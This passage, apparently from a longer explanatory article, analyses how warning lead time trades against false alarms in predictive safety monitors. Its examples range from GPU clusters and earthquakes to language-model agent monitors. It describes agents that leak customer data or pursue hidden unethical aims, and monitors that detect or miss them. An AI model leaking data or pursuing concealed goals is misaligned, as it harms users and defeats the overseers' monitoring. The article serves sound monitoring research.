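# Warning lead time in predictive safety monitors, and how it trades against false alarms

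## What lead time measures and why longer warnings bring more false alarms

A predictive safety monitor is a program that watches another system as it runs and raises an alarm when that system looks likely to break a rule. The system may be a self-driving car, a robot arm, a language model that operates software tools, or a hospital patient. The warning lead time is the time between the alarm and the violation it warns of. Designers want a long lead time because responding to an alarm takes time. They also want few false alarms, which are alarms on runs that would have ended without a violation, but in most systems a longer lead time brings more of them.

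In computer science the idea belongs to runtime verification, which checks a program's behaviour against formal rules as it runs. A classical runtime monitor reads the events so far and reports a violation when one occurs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contrasts this with predictive runtime verification, which estimates the probability of a violation before it occurs. In one of its examples, a language model trained on driving logs predicts that a car will very likely brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing, and the monitor uses that forecast to assess the danger sooner than it could from the observed events alone.

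Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give a definition exact enough to build on. Let $h$ be the history of a run so far, and let $f(h)$ be a verdict on it: the rule is satisfied, violated, or neither yet. Let $\pi$ be the set of verdict sequences that one wants to catch, for instance every sequence with "violated" somewhere in it. A predictive monitor is then a program that computes

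$$\hat f^{\,k}_{\pi}(h)=\Pr\big[(f(h_0),\,f(h_1),\,\dots,\,f(h_k))\in\pi\big]$$

where $h_0$ is the history now and $h_j$ the history $j$ steps later. In words, it computes the probability that the bad pattern shows up in the current step or the next $k$. The number $k$ is the horizon. A second number, the threshold, is the level of estimated risk at which the monitor raises an alarm and sets off an intervention, such as a stop, a new prompt or a human check. To get the estimate, Alamdari and her co-authors let the system run ahead: they sample several continuations of $k$ steps, check each against the rule, and take the share that breaks it. Their experiments with language-model agents use $k=3$.

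The horizon $k$ sets how far ahead the monitor predicts, and therefore how long an alarm has to come true before it counts as false. With $k=3$, a correct alarm can come at most three steps early.

### The subtraction and the choices inside it

Lead time is the time of the violation minus the time of the first alarm:

$$L = t_{\text{violation}} - t_{\text{first alarm}}$$

A positive lead time means the alarm came early, and a negative one means it came too late. Two people can calculate different lead times from the same log because they must first decide how to interpret almost every term in the definition.

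Lead time depends on when the violation is said to occur. A collision has a clear moment, but researchers often have to choose one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks language models through fine-tuning, a round of extra training on a narrower set of examples, and looks for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that such training can cause. It places the violation at the first training step where measured misalignment crosses 6%. If the threshold were 10% instead, the violation would come later in any run where misalignment climbs gradually, and the same monitor with the same alarm rule would have a longer lead time.

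*Predictive Varanus* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks a system's events against a formal model of it, measures lead in events. In one test, the monitor reached its verdict at event 9 and the offending event was number 11, so the lead was two events. Such counts are hard to apply to other systems. A software agent's step may be a file read that takes a fraction of a second or a test suite that runs for an hour, so an operator learns little from a lead of "three steps" without knowing how long the steps last. The monitor's own computing time also shortens the lead, and a monitor that samples continuations has to generate them before it can raise an alarm.

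A noisy risk score can cross the threshold once and fall straight back, so designers must also decide whether such a crossing counts as the first alarm. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, a system that predicts failures of graphics processors (GPUs) in a computing cluster of ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Falcon issues a warning only if at least N of the latest K scores exceed the threshold. For remapping failures, a type of memory problem, removing that rule raised the detection rate (the share of failures Falcon warned of) from 0.423 to 0.692 but lowered precision (the share of warnings that proved right) from 0.611 to 0.290.

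On a fixed stream of scores, a rule of this kind can only delay an alarm or remove it, yet the median lead time was longer with the rule (22.00 hours) than without it (21.02 hours). For overheating faults, the medians were 23.02 hours with the rule and 9.02 hours without it. The most likely reason is that the medians cover only detected failures, and the set of detected failures changed along with the rule.

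Falcon also shows that one system can have two horizons. Sun and colleagues trained it on windows labeled positive if a maintenance ticket for the fault arrives within six hours. In the evaluation, a warning counts as correct if the ticket arrives within 48 hours, the period that ByteDance's operators considered useful. A warning ten hours ahead is therefore correct in the evaluation even though its window would be labeled negative in training. The wide evaluation window also makes long lead times easy to achieve by chance. An alarm placed at random in a 48-hour window would have a median lead time of 24 hours, and Falcon's medians across four fault types range from 17.34 to 35.57 hours. These lead times are meaningful only alongside Falcon's precision, because random alarms could match many of them but would mostly be false.

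The choice of summary statistic can change how much warning a monitor appears to give. In the fine-tuning study, 24 runs had both an alarm and a violation. The alarm came before the violation in 4 runs, at the same step in 16, and after it in 4. The mean lead time was +0.4 steps, the median was 0, and the range was −10 to +20. All of these figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the maximum would think the monitor gives 20 steps of warning, when in most runs it gives none.

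### Leaving out the misses

A violation without an alarm has no lead time, so most studies drop it from the average. This looks harmless and isn't.

Suppose ten runs end in a violation. Monitor A catches all ten, five of them 10 steps ahead and the five harder ones 2 steps ahead, so its mean lead is 6 steps. Monitor B catches only the five easier ones, also 10 steps ahead, so its mean lead is 10 steps. B's mean is higher because it leaves out the five violations B missed. Counting each miss as a lead of zero lowers B's mean to 5 steps, below A's.

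Counting a miss as zero is somewhat arbitrary, but A and B can also be compared by response time, which is the time needed to receive an alarm, decide, and carry out the intervention. If that takes 2 steps or less, A allows ten rescues and B allows five. If it takes between 2 and 10 steps, both allow five, and beyond 10 neither allows any. Leaving false alarms aside for now, B does no better than A at any response time, even though B has the longer mean lead.

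In the GPU data, Falcon had a median lead of 22 hours on remapping failures, while a standard recurrent neural network, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues compared it with, had 2.75 hours. But Falcon detected 42.3% of the failures, and the network detected 88.5%. Sun and colleagues state that they report lead only for detected cases, so the 22 hours describe a minority of the failures. If misses count as zero lead, Falcon's median falls to zero, because it missed more than half, while the network's stays positive. The network's precision was lower, however, at 0.343 against Falcon's 0.611, so these results do not make it the better monitor. On F1, a score that combines precision with detection rate, the two nearly tie, at 0.495 for the network and 0.500 for Falcon.

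The same filter applies in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), which tests monitors that check a language model's text as it appears. The paper labels each output as safe or unsafe as a whole, so there is no single moment of violation from which to compute a lead time. It instead reports detection delay, the fraction of the output that has appeared when the alarm comes, averaged over the unsafe outputs that the monitor correctly flagged. In the paper's test on mathematical reasoning, simple monitors with one fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half the text, while more elaborate statistical monitors caught more of them but much later. Some of that gap may exist because the elaborate monitors are slower, and some may come from their extra catches, if the wrong solutions that only they caught also become detectable late.

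All of these measurements require data from runs in which the monitor recorded its alarms but nobody acted on them, because the time of the violation can be observed only if nobody intervenes. The base rate, which is the share of all runs that would end in a violation without intervention, must be measured on such runs too.

### Two false-alarm statistics with nearly the same name

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs on which the monitor raised an alarm. The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that were false, which equals one minus precision. The two can differ widely when violations are rare.

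The textbook case is a set of tornado forecasts that Finley issued in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the counts: 28 tornadoes forecast and observed, 72 forecast that never came, 23 that came without a forecast, and 2,680 quiet cases that Finley rightly called quiet. The false-alarm ratio is 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false-alarm rate is 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Someone selling the forecasts would quote the second number and someone who had spent the season running to the cellar would quote the first. (Finley was right 96.6% of the time. A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.)

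Professionals confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), which corrects its authors' own earlier mistake, surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The paper recommends stating how the statistic was calculated. This helps even when the term is correct, because the ratio's definition also varies. The Japan Meteorological Agency uses the number of forecast events as the denominator, but notes that the total number of cases is sometimes used instead. On Finley's table, that change lowers the ratio from 72% to 2.6%.

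A further gap opens between rates per step and rates per run. A monitor that checks a run at every step gets a fresh chance to be wrong each time. If it raises a false alarm with probability 1% at each step, independently, then over 50 steps the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

Real scores are seldom independent from one step to the next, and a monitor that is wrong at step 10 tends to be wrong again at step 11, so the true figure usually lies lower. It can lie anywhere between 1% and 50%, which is a good reason to measure it by run. Schirmer and colleagues do so. Their false-alarm risk is the probability that a safe output sets off an alarm at any step:

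$$\mathcal R(\lambda)=\Pr(\exists\, t\ge 1: s_t<\lambda \mid \text{safe})$$

Here $s_t$ is a safety score, and the alarm sounds when it is below the cut-off $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore brings more alarms, the opposite of raising a threshold on a risk score.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) show in *E-valuator* how much repeated checking can raise the false-alarm rate. They monitor language-model agents with a verifier, a second model that scores the run after each action. A false alarm means flagging a run that would have produced a correct answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer, they stopped a run whenever its score dropped below 0.4. This rule was meant to hold the false-alarm rate at 40%, but the actual rate was 60%. To correct for this, they set the threshold by run. They record the most alarming value that each successful run in a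 calibration set reached, then place the threshold high in the distribution of those values. Applied to the raw scores, this method cut the false-alarm rate to 12% but also cut the detection rate from 84% to 36%. They also applied it to a statistic that measures how much likelier the whole sequence of scores is on a failing run than on a successful one, which gave a false-alarm rate of 31% and a detection rate of 78%.

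The number of false alarms also depends on whether a monitor is scored by checkpoint or by run. The fine-tuning study reports five false positives, or 2.0%, when each saved checkpoint of the model is scored separately. All five fell on runs that later crossed the 6% line, so they count as early warnings when scored by run.

### A thousand runs

A small example shows why a longer lead time usually brings more false alarms. Out of 1,000 runs of some system, 500 reach a first stage of trouble, 200 of those go on to a second stage, and 100 of those 200 end in a violation. Each of these transitions takes one step. The monitor can observe only which stage a run has reached, so its designer can only choose the stage at which it raises the alarm.

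| Alarm at | Lead | Alarms | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 1 step | 200 | 100 | 11.1% | 50% |
| Stage 1 | 2 steps | 500 | 400 | 44.4% | 20% |
| Start | 3 steps | 1,000 | 900 | 100% | 10% |

Every setting catches all 100 violations, but the extra steps of lead time bring more false alarms. At the setting in the last row, the monitor raises an alarm on every run.

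The monitor in this example works correctly. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that exactly 20% of the runs to which it assigns a 20% risk end in a violation. A calibrated monitor's precision equals the risk at the moment it fires, so its precision at stage 1 is 20%. That risk is low early in a run because most runs that look the same at that point end without a violation.

One line of algebra gives the false-alarm rate. Write $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $p$ for the risk at the moment of the alarm. Each true alarm then brings $(1-p)/p$ false ones with it, and the false-alarm rate is

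$$\frac{d\,b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $b=0.1$ and $d=1$, alarms that fire at risks of 50%, 20% and 10% produce one, four and nine false alarms per true one, which reproduces the false-alarm rates of 11.1%, 44.4% and 100% in the table. The formula also helps explain why, as Sadhuka and colleagues remark, calibrating a verifier's scores does not by itself control the false-alarm rate. If the scores are calibrated, 20% of the alarms fired at a risk of 20% will be true, but the number of safe runs that reach that risk still depends on the base rate and on how the runs unfold.

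A lower base rate also reduces precision. The stage 2 alarm detects every violation and has an 11.1% false-alarm rate, which gives it 50% precision when 10% of runs violate. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision drops to about 8% when only 1% of runs violate. Anyone who tests a monitor on a data set with many failures and then installs it where failures are rare should expect a similar drop.

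A better monitor can sometimes give longer warnings without more false alarms. Suppose a new sensor can identify at stage 1 which 200 of the 500 runs will move on to stage 2. The monitor can then fire on only those 200, two steps ahead and with 50% precision, so the extra step of lead time adds no false alarms. But if the outcome depends on something that has not happened yet, such as whether another driver brakes, no sensor can detect it at stage 1. The tradeoff therefore depends partly on the monitor and partly on how predictable the events are, and a curve of lead time against false alarms for a single monitor does not show how much each contributes.

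Seismologists have tried to work out how far the physics of earthquakes limits warning time. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) reason that nobody can expect strong shaking from a quake unless it is very close or has already grown very large, so some minimum time must pass before any system has reason to warn of it. They found that people who ask for alerts at a low level of shaking get longer warnings on average than people who ask only for alerts of severe shaking. The longer warnings come with more false alarms. As Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* explains, an alert that leaves time to take cover may have to go out before the strength of the quake is clear.

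In a follow-up study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that knows a quake's final size and position the instant the rupture begins. The system still raises false alerts and misses damaging shaking, because the shaking at a given spot typically varies around even the best prediction by about a factor of two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and set the alert at an acceleration of 20% of gravity. Excluding the quakes for which the system was rightly silent, 25% of outcomes were correct alerts, 63% were misses, and the remaining 12% or so were false alerts. They recommend that people who can tolerate false alerts set the alerting level well below the level that does damage, which brings many needless warnings but few misses.

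Predictive Varanus is an extreme case because it gives a negative verdict only when its formal model leaves no way for the rule to hold. The risk is then 100%, so there are no false alarms if the model is right. In the tests, the lead time was at most two events and sometimes zero. A designer who wants a longer lead time has to accept alarms about violations that might not happen.

### What the alarms cost

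Whether 400 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. For the same 1,000 runs, we assume that every alarm triggers one intervention, and that a violation does 20 units of harm and an intervention does 1. We also assume that intervening one step ahead prevents 30% of the violations, two steps ahead 90%, and three steps ahead all of them.

| Setting | Interventions | Violations left | Total, intervention at 1 | Total, intervention at 5 |
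|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Stage 2 (1 step) | 200 | 70 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Stage 1 (2 steps) | 500 | 10 | 700 | 2,700 |
| Start (3 steps) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At a weight of 1, the middle setting is clearly best. The most precise setting does worst because, although half of its warnings are correct, most of those come too late to help. At a weight of 5, every setting is worse than no monitor, even the one that prevents every violation.

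Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the alarm's precision, times the share of violations that the intervention prevents, times the loss from a violation, exceeds the loss from intervening. For the three settings, that product is 3 at stage 2, 3.6 at stage 1 and 2 at the start. If the loss from intervening is above 3.6, the operator should switch the monitor off. If it is below 0.4, intervening on every run from the start is best, and between 0.4 and 3.6 the stage 1 setting is best. The same condition also gives the highest false-alarm rate at which an intervention is still worthwhile, which can be very low. In one robot experiment in *RESCUE* (2026), that limit was 1.01%, while the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

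The example favors intervening because it assumes that a needless intervention incurs a fixed penalty and does no other harm. That assumption is reasonable for an extra check by a human, but poor for an emergency stop in fast traffic.

In this example, increasing the lead time from one step to two raises the share of violations prevented from 30% to 90%, because most interventions need more than one step to work. A third step prevents 10 more violations, worth 200, and adds 500 interventions. If it prevented no more violations, it would only add interventions. Lead time beyond the response time has no value unless it makes the intervention more effective or less burdensome.

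Chakravertty and Ravvan (2026), in *Argus*, measured the effect of lead time on a small scale. Amazon rents out spare cloud computers at a discount and can take them back at two minutes' notice, so a training job on one has to save its progress and move within that time. They interrupted a synthetic job every 20 seconds on average and varied how far ahead of the interruption it saved and moved, from 2 seconds to 60. The job lost no work at any setting, because saving was nearly instant. With longer leads, though, the total running time rose from 73 seconds to 218, as the job saved its progress about 93 times instead of about 5. They ran each setting only five times and set the lead by hand instead of using a predictor, so the figures are no guide to a real cluster. Saving a large model's state there takes far longer, so the shortest useful lead would also be longer.

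Hours of warning can be useful when they give operators more ways to respond. ByteDance's operators chose 48 hours because it gives them time to inspect a suspect GPU, move its work elsewhere or schedule a repair. Even so, when the company put Falcon into production for remapping failures, it tuned the system for precision. Each warning requires staff to migrate work, run diagnostics and inspect the GPU manually, whether or not it was going to fail.

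## An agent monitor that warns 3.7 steps ahead

A language-model agent repeatedly picks an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, and uses the result to pick the next one. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails containing personal details, saves the material to a working file and emails it out without removing the raw customer data. Each step looks routine, but together they leak data. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor meant to predict such leaks. In the paper's test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised an alarm on 11.8% of the safe runs. A rule based only on the type of task gets almost the same figures.

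### From three facts to a probability

After each step, the monitor summarizes the run so far in three values. Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a five-level scale from none to credentials. Tool power is the strongest kind of tool it has used: reading only, writing files, running code, or reaching the network. Reversibility records whether someone could still undo the agent's actions fully, partly or not at all. Data exposure and tool power never fall during a run, so an agent that has read a password stays at the credentials level.

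The three scales allow 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and twelve rules sort these into five risk levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL and VIOLATED. An agent that has read sensitive data and done nothing else is at MILD. If it then uses a network tool, it moves to CRITICAL. If nobody can undo the action, the run counts as VIOLATED from then on.

Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the sequence of levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. They estimated its probabilities by counting 2,375 transitions in 285 training runs:

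| From | to SAFE | to MILD | to ELEVATED | to CRITICAL | to VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| MILD | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| VIOLATED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a violation within $h$ steps follows by multiplying the matrix by itself $h$ times and reading off the last column. For a run at MILD, the one-step risk is simply the last entry of its row, 0.13. Within two steps, the run can violate at once, stay at MILD and violate on the next step, or rise to ELEVATED and violate from there:

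$$0.13 + 0.74\times 0.13 + 0.13\times 0.07 \approx 0.235$$

Carrying on to five steps with these rounded entries gives about 45%, close to the 46.3% in the paper.

The simple chain assumes that the next level depends only on the current one, which is a rough approximation. A model that also used the previous level predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the simple chain.

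A run at CRITICAL has a five-step risk of 29.5%, well below the 46.3% at MILD, although CRITICAL is supposed to be worse. Dhodapkar and Pishori trace this to the mix of tasks. Runs at MILD come disproportionately from communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while runs at CRITICAL come from every kind of task. Because the pooled matrix partly reflected task type, they fitted a separate matrix for each type. In communication tasks, the five-step risk is 85.1% from MILD and 96.9% from ELEVATED. In data-handling tasks, it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and code debugging, it stays below 5% from every level.

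### Why an alarm needs a deadline

At each step, 7% of the runs in CRITICAL commit a violation and the rest stay in CRITICAL. The share still without a violation after $h$ steps is $0.93^h$, which is 48% after ten steps, 3% after fifty, and zero in the limit. Every lower level eventually leads upward, so under this model every run ends in a violation with probability 1.

Under the model, an alarm that predicts a violation at some unspecified time can never be false. A monitor could raise it at the first step of every run, and each alarm would count as correct, though early. An alarm can be wrong only if it specifies a horizon, such as "within five steps".

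Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real agents finish their task and stop, and 171 of their 357 runs ended without a violation. The chain has no level for "finished", so it predicts violations that never had time to happen. Their test treats the end of the run as the deadline, so an alarm is false if the agent finishes without a violation.

### The test and its baselines

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 scenarios, ten for each of the four task types. Claude Sonnet worked through each scenario 5 to 10 times in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps (mean 8.3). The researchers set aside 72 runs for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without. The comparison includes a keyword monitor, which flags network tools and any code run on sensitive data, and a language model, Claude Haiku, which judges each action either alone or with the three most recent actions in view.

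| Monitor | Detection rate (95% interval) | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Markov monitor | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |
| Judge, single action | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
| Judge, three actions | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |
| Keyword monitor | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |

The keyword monitor's 44.7% detection rate is surprisingly low, given that every violation in this scheme involves a network tool. A monitor that flags network tools should fire on all of them, at the latest on the violating step itself. The figure makes sense only if an alarm must come before the violation to count as a detection, and Dhodapkar and Pishori do say that the keyword monitor often flags too late. This is a sensible way to score a predictive monitor, but it means the baselines' low scores reflect late alarms as well as missed violations.

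The mean lead of 3.7 steps (median 4) covers only the violations the monitor caught. It missed two of 38, and counting those as zero steps lowers the mean to about 3.5. Most leads fall between 2 and 7 steps.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent when the runs are repeats of 40 scenarios. Unless the split kept all runs of a scenario together, most test runs also had near-copies in the training set. The false-alarm rate is based on only 34 safe runs, so one more false alarm would raise it by about three percentage points.

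### How far the task type gets on its own

The number of violations in each task type suggests a much simpler monitor:

| Task type | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A rule that raises an alarm only at the first step of every communication or data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These figures are calculated from the paper's counts for all 357 runs but do not appear in the paper. The rule uses no information about the agent's actions, yet it warns earlier than the Markov monitor because it fires at the earliest possible step.

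The match may be even closer on the test set. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of task types and outcomes the same in training and test. A fifth of each group gives about 20 communication runs, all violating, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them violating. That leaves 2 violations among the technical tasks. The rule would then catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Both percentages are the same as the published figures.

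The verdicts seem to depend mostly on task type, although the match does not prove that the monitor and the rule flag the same runs. The paper reports good results at thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. If the monitor applies such a threshold to the five-step risks, every data-handling run is above it and every technical run is below it at every level, so in three of the four task types nothing the agent does can change the verdict. The paper allows a separate threshold for each task type, so the actual settings may differ. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tried a version of the monitor that remembers the previous level, and it scored the same 94.7% and 11.8%. They take this as a sign that the extra memory has no practical benefit, but one would also expect the same scores if the level hardly mattered.

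The rule and the Markov monitor both need to know the task type, so this requirement gives the rule no unfair advantage over the monitor. An operator may not know the task type, but Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest getting it from the agent's instructions. The judges had to rely on the recent actions, so much of the monitor's advantage over them could come from knowing the task type.

The task type is still useful as a warning. An operator who learns that agents with email access leak data in every communication task should change the tools or the instructions before the next run. But that decision applies to a whole class of tasks and needs no alarm during a run. Showing that a monitor can pick out the bad runs within a task type requires a type with many safe and many unsafe runs. Data handling comes closest, but its share of the test set contains about four safe runs.

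### What the labels count as a leak

Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge the more basic problem that their labels depend on which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were, and ignore the content of what it sent. An agent that reads customer records, strips out the personal details and emails a clean summary gets the same VIOLATED label as one that emails the records. They note that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

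This may inflate the result a lot. A communication task usually asks the agent to send something, so a monitor that predicts a violation there is partly predicting that the agent will do its job. If, for illustration, the agent had sent properly cleaned text in half of the 100 communication runs, the task-type rule would flag 70 of 221 safe runs, or 32%. The Markov monitor would do about as badly if it still flagged the same runs.

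The labels also determine where the lead is counted from. In *StepSafe* (2026), annotators mark three moments in an unsafe run: the first action that reveals preparation for the unsafe act, the action that crosses the boundary, and the action that does irreversible harm. If an agent copies customer records into a shared folder at step 5 and emails them to an outsider at step 8, an alarm at step 4 comes one step before the crossing and four steps before the harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori count from the irreversible act, which gives the longer lead. That suits an operator who wants to stop the email, but one who also wants to prevent the copying gets only one step of warning.

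### Four steps in seconds

The paper gives the lead in steps, not clock time, but measurements on other agents allow a rough conversion. Each step is a wait for the model followed by a tool call. In the calibration calls of *Held While Waiting* (2026), the median wait for the model was 4.23 seconds. About 3.5 seconds of that was a fixed delay, which fell to around one second in deployment. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second. Four steps with these timings would last about 20 seconds or less.

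A few tool calls in *TraceLab* ran for minutes, which raised the mean to 16.8 seconds per call. At that mean, four steps last nearly a minute and a half. Whole runs vary even more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten agent applications, whose runs lasted from seconds to several hours.

Twenty seconds is plenty of time for an automatic block. The monitor's lookup takes under a thousandth of a millisecond, although on 15% of steps a language model must first classify the action. Twenty seconds is too short for a person, who has to notice the alarm, read what the agent has done and decide what to do.

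Unlike a car, an agent can usually be paused by software. The monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and can pause the run until a human approves. The pause doesn't use up any lead time, so the person can take an hour to decide. But each pause delays the run, even when the alarm is false.

Since the labels come from the same rules that the monitor applies, the monitor could instead block any proposed action that would turn the run VIOLATED. This would stop practically every labelled violation with practically no false alarms, at a lead of zero steps. Early warning is worth having only if it improves on this check. It might do so where a last-moment block would leave the task undone. For example, a warning could remind the agent to leave out personal data before it writes an email. Dhodapkar and Pishori list such a warning among the possible responses, but they tested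 only the alarms.

### Earliness as a share of the run

Other researchers measure earliness by how much of a run the monitor has seen. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this with 1,000 runs of 5 to 10 steps, which GPT-5-mini wrote across five fields. The runs come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical. In both, the agent carries out the same task, such as organising PhD admissions, so a monitor cannot use the task type as a shortcut. In the unethical run, the agent also pursues a hidden aim, such as favouring certain applicants. Every step before the first openly unethical one is supposed to look defensible by itself.

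The monitor receives only steps before the openly unethical one and has to predict whether the run will turn unethical. Its Prefix Foresight F1, written PFF($p$), is its F1 score (the combination of precision and detection rate used earlier for Falcon) when it receives the first $p$ percent of those steps.

Both members of a pair share a task, so knowing the task doesn't help a monitor tell them apart. A monitor that always answers "unethical" has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model compared, gets exactly this score in all five fields. Google's Gemma3-27B does best among the ranked models, with a PFF(100) of 0.839, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gets 0.815. GPT-5-mini reaches 0.852, but the paper leaves it out of the ranking because it generated the data. Specialised safety classifiers score 0.175 to 0.261, much worse than always answering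 "unethical".

Human annotators score 0.907. This figure is somewhat inflated because the paper dropped annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, and the remaining annotators agreed only moderately. They also scored lower, at 0.76 to 0.86, on complete runs where the unethical act was visible, which suggests the human results are quite noisy. Most of the models tested on complete runs were almost always right, so their difficulty is with prediction.

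On the academic runs, Gemma3-27B's F1 score falls from 0.891 with all the permitted steps to 0.249 with only the first 40%. That is far below the 0.667 it would get by flagging every run, which suggests that it rarely raised an alarm. If its few alarms were mostly right, it caught only about one unethical run in seven. An operator cannot tell from F1 alone, however, whether a low score comes from missed runs or false alarms. GPT-4o's score rises from 0.706 to 0.831 when it sees only the first 40% of steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that later steps carry more evidence.

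*PreAct-Bench* also recalculates its results for a setting where only 8% of runs are unethical. The 8% is the share of malicious requests in real chat logs, which the paper describes as only a stand-in. At that rate, Gemma3-27B would miss 14% of the unethical runs, and 65% of its alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but miss 31% of the unethical runs. No model in the main comparison meets the paper's lenient standard for a useful monitor, which is to miss at most 25% of unethical runs with at least 70% precision. The same correction lowers the precision of Dhodapkar and Pishori's Markov monitor to about 41%, from 90% on their test set, where more than half the runs contain violations.

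*JANUS* (2026) similarly reports that judging early lets more attacks through. Its guard model, VANGUARD, watched agents on three safety benchmarks. Attacks succeeded at an average rate of 28.0% when the guard saw only the first quarter of each run, 17.5% when it saw half, 12.1% when it saw three quarters and 7.2% when it saw the whole run. These rates cover missed attacks and don't measure how often the guard interrupted harmless runs.

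Both tests cut the run at a fixed percentage. A live monitor cannot do that, because the length of the run isn't known until it ends. The monitor has to decide after every step whether to raise an alarm.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the monitor raise an alarm at any point in a run, then measure lead as the share of the run remaining at the first alarm. They average this over all failed runs, counting misses as zero. Their monitor predicts task failure rather than safety violations, but lead can be measured the same way for both. They used more than 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer-service dialogues with tools), SkillsBench (coding) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

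For each benchmark, they trained monitors with different horizons. A monitor with a horizon of 3 learns to score a run high if it will fail within three steps, and one with an unlimited horizon learns to give a high score at any point in a failing run. They then set every threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. In the settings below, the actual rates ranged from 7.4% to 12.3%.

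| Benchmark (mean run length) | Detection, horizon 3 | Lead, horizon 3 | Detection, no limit | Lead, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (9.3 steps) | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (15.5 steps) | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (32.4 steps) | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (36.9 steps) | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

With false alarms held roughly constant, a longer horizon gives a much longer lead, but the monitor misses more failures on three of the four benchmarks. On TerminalBench, 22.4% of an average run is about eight steps, so even the monitor with a three-step horizon often fires well before the window it was trained to flag. The evaluation counts these early alarms as correct because the run eventually failed.

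A monitor's detection rate should be reported with its lead time. For example, a simple anomaly detector based on principal component analysis, a standard way to spot unusual data, caught every failure on three of the benchmarks and flagged under 10% of successful runs. But its lead was only 4% to 8% of the run, which is between one and two steps on TerminalBench.

WebArena is the exception in the table, since both detection and lead improve. One possible reason, similar to the task-type problem, is that the monitor can recognise which agent produced a run. Of WebArena's 6,047 runs, 4,425 come from 2023 agents. An earlier version of the paper, with almost exactly that many runs, reports a success rate of 7.9%, compared with 22.4% for the enlarged set, so the newer agents must have succeeded about 62% of the time. An alarm at the first step of every 2023 run would catch roughly 87% of all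 failures and flag 26% of the successes. That exceeds the 10% false-alarm budget, but it shows that recognising the agent would help a monitor predict failure before anything has gone wrong.

Huang and colleagues also compared their monitor with a simpler model that averages everything in the run so far and ignores the order of events. Using the order clearly helped predict failures within three steps on WebArena and SkillsBench. At horizons of 16 steps or more, the simpler model ranked the risks as well or better. Its average includes any errors the agent has already made, so it reflects more than the task and the agent's identity. Still, it seems that a monitor can often detect early that a run is the kind that fails, and that the order of events matters mainly when the failure is close.

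## Driver handovers, road hazards and plasma disruptions: counting only warnings that arrive in time

Even when misses count as zero, an average lead of 5 steps can mean 5 steps of warning before every failure, or 50 steps before one failure in ten and none before the rest.

The main alternative to an average lead fixes two numbers in advance. One is a budget $b$, the number of false alarms that the operator will tolerate. The other is a minimum lead $\ell$, which should come from the response time. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor uses up the budget, and then reports

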